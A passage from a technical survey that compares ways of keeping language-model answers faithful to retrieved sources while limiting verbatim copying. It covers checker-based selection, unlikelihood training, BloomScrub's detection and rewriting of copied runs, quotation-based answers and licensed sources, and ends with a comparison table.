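The selector copied much less than the baseline and was about as faithful, so it improved the trade-off. But it gained only 2.5 of the 16.9 points that the oracle gained at almost the same coverage. With the stricter threshold, it was more faithful mainly because it chose headlines that copied more.

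Much of the gap comes from the checker. Faithful, reworded headlines were available, but the selector often missed them. FactCC's original training suits it poorly to judging free paraphrases, and 800 more examples could only partly correct this. Newer checkers such as MiniCheck, whose scores hardly change when text is paraphrased, might close more of the gap.

The oracle's score is also somewhat too high. The same three votes determined both which headlines it chose and how they scored, so its score rose whenever annotators were generous by chance. A new group of annotators would probably have rejected more than 2 percent of its choices.

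A more cautious oracle kept the baseline's headline if annotators accepted it and otherwise switched to a model that copied more. Faithfulness rose to 89.6 percent, while coverage rose by only 1.6 points. A system could do something similar by using the source's words only when a paraphrase fails its check, though it would again depend on the checker.

Developers can also use a checker's labels to train the model that writes. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark unsupported words in summaries, then compared three ways of training on those marks. One of them, unlikelihood training, adds a loss of −log(1 − *p*) for each marked token, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The loss is large when *p* is high, so training pushes *p* down.

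Llama 3.1 8B's G-Eval score on summaries of chat conversations rose from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5, and its AlignScore from 0.900 to 0.918. The model may have learned to copy more, because words that occur in the source are less likely to be marked as unsupported. The paper doesn't report coverage, or how much the summaries copied, so readers can't calculate the model's effective faithfulness.

### Rewriting long copied runs

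Other designs start from reproduction and try to remove it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, built BloomScrub, which searches a finished answer for long runs of protected text and has a model rewrite them:

1. Before anyone uses the system, a program stores every run of 25 characters from the protected texts in a Bloom filter. This compact index sometimes reports a match that isn't there, but never misses one that is.
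2. The program looks up every 25-character run in the answer and merges overlapping matches. For example, 26 matches in a row make a copied run of 50 characters.
3. If a run exceeds the limit, a language model paraphrases the whole answer, with an instruction to rewrite the longest run completely.
4. The program checks the new version and repeats the process up to five times. If a long run remains, the system can refuse to answer.

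With refusals switched on, the program blocks any answer that contains a run longer than the limit from the indexed texts. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model rewrites.

It covers only exact copying from texts in the index. With a 50-character limit, the lightly edited Supreme Court sentence and a scene-by-scene retelling of a novel would both pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing verbatim quotations does not by itself rule out infringement.

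They tested the method on memorized text, not retrieved pages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on news articles until it could recite parts of them, then gave it the start of each article to continue. About a fifth of the original outputs contained a copied run of more than 100 characters, and rewriting removed almost all of these. After rewriting, runs of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9 percent of outputs for *New York Times* articles and 5.6 percent for CNN articles. The system eliminated those by refusing to answer, so it presumably refused in about that many cases.

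The table shows the loss in quality for the CNN articles. A language model rated each output from 1 to 5 on how relevant it was, how well it agreed with the real article and how well it avoided invented details. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Relevance | Agreement with the article | Absence of invention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Rewriting | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
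| Rewriting and refusals | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Reversed context-aware decoding | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The last row is an older method that reverses context-aware decoding. It retrieves the protected article and lowers the probability of words that the article would make more likely. This reduces copying by steering the model away from its source, and the method had the worst score for invention.

Zhang and colleagues judge that the rewritten text kept its quality, but its scores for agreement and invention fell by 0.3 and 0.4 points. The drops were smaller on the *New York Times* articles, at 0.1 and 0.2 points. The researchers also found that the model answered factual questions about the articles as well as before. This is weak evidence that quality was preserved, because answers to such questions are usually a few words long and would rarely trigger a rewrite.

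The paper's example shows how rewriting can add errors. The original output, about an official in Saddam Hussein's government, began mid-sentence with the words "chemical nickname". After two rewrites, the text described the man as an "infamous chemical engineer". The original also said that his execution had been delayed for political rather than legal reasons. The final version gave nearly the opposite explanation, attributing the delay to the complexity of the trials and the need for thorough investigations.

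The rewriting model made these changes without access to the article, and no step checked whether the meaning had changed. A retrieval-grounded system could do better by giving the rewriting model the retrieved source, then testing each new sentence against it with an entailment checker. It could also search only the retrieved passages for copied runs, which is much simpler than indexing a large archive. The experiment did not test these methods.

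A strict length limit also blocks harmless text. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is 62 characters long, so a system with a 50-character limit could not name it. Paraphrasing the words inside quotation marks to meet the limit would create the kind of false quotation that the BBC found in news assistants' answers.

### Short quotations joined by paraphrase

A system can quote the source only where the exact words matter and paraphrase the rest. For the blood-pressure question, it might answer that the drug helped younger adults but "had no effect in older patients". The quotation preserves the finding that a careless paraphrase is most likely to lose, and the system can word the rest of the sentence to suit the reader.

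*SEMQA* (2023) introduced a dataset for answers of this kind. The people who wrote its model answers were given a question and several passages, and they copied informative spans wherever possible and joined them with their own words. The interface colored each span to show its source. Slobodkin and colleagues consider this format too restrictive for summaries of several documents, which need more rewording.

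Short quotations can also make an answer look better supported than it is. Worledge and colleagues point out that many systems quote only names, dates or fragments that are too short to contain a full claim. An answer could quote "older patients" and then claim without support that a drug helped them. In Worledge and colleagues' own system, the quoted passages had to support the whole sentence, including the words between the quotations.

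Two projects try to make answers easier to verify by having models quote their training data. They count a 25-character match as a success, but BloomScrub looks for matches of that length as a sign of risk.

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents CHyD, a method meant to guarantee that marked quotations are exact in an otherwise freely worded answer. One of its test sets concerns aircraft maintenance, where the paper treats exact quotation as mandatory. The guarantee can't cover the words between the quotations. A language model wrote those words in the test set's reference answers, and the paper acknowledges that this introduces biases.

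The poor results for CP-Link suggest that the connecting text needs its own check. A system that combines the better parts of these designs could work as follows:

1. Select exact passages from the sources, including any qualifiers and the names that pronouns refer to.
2. Write the answer from those passages, quoting short phrases where the wording matters, such as limits, figures and disputed statements.
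3. Search the source for each quotation and confirm who said it.
4. Check whether the selected passages support each full sentence, and rewrite or quote if they do not.
5. Look for long copied runs outside quotation marks, and repeat the fourth step after any rewrite.

The experiments described here tested parts of this sequence but not the whole. The fourth step relies on a checker, and Ladhak and colleagues' selector shows how much a weak checker can harm the results.

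### Licensing the sources

An operator can avoid some of this work by using sources it has permission to copy. Recski and colleagues did so with the ACL Anthology, which has published papers under the CC BY 4.0 license since 2016. The license lets anyone reuse the text if they give credit. The researchers removed about 5,000 papers that the license didn't cover because they belonged to outside publishers.

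A license makes quotation lawful within its terms, so the system can show readers the exact wording, which makes checking easier. It does not prevent the system from selecting passages badly or paraphrasing them unfaithfully. Relying on licensed text can also narrow the evidence, since the system cannot quote one of the 5,000 missing papers even if that paper has the best answer. Most news publishers do not offer open licenses, so an operator would have to negotiate with them and pay.

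An operator can also combine licenses with a filter. Zhang and colleagues note that the operator can change which texts BloomScrub indexes after signing a new agreement. The system would then quote licensed sources freely and limit copying from the others.

### How the designs compare

In the table, "not tested" means that the studies described in this section did not measure that quality for the design.

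| Design | Faithfulness | Reproduction | Usefulness | Ease of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return only source spans (Recski and colleagues) | Exact wording, but an F1 of only 54% for selecting evidence | Complete by design; the license permits it | Not tested | Not tested |
| Train the model to copy (Long and colleagues) | 92.8% on FaithEval, where following a false source counts as correct | Legal risk not tested | Not tested with readers | Not tested |
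| Choose evidence first (Slobodkin and colleagues) | Support rose from 88% to 94% for questions but fell from 89% to 80% for summaries | Not tested | Helpfulness of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.7 | 41% to 53% less time |
| Keep the most reworded version that passes (Ladhak and colleagues) | 84%, compared with 83% for the baseline and 98% for the oracle | Coverage fell from 76% to 65%; legal risk not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
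| Rewrite long copied runs (Zhang and colleagues) | Agreement with CNN articles fell from 2.8 to 2.5 out of 5 | No long runs from indexed texts if the system can refuse; close paraphrase not covered | Relevance fell from 3.5 to 3.3 out of 5; not tested with readers | Not tested |
| Short quotations with checked paraphrase | Full combination not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Use licensed sources | No direct effect | Lawful within the license's terms | Effect of missing sources not tested | Not tested |
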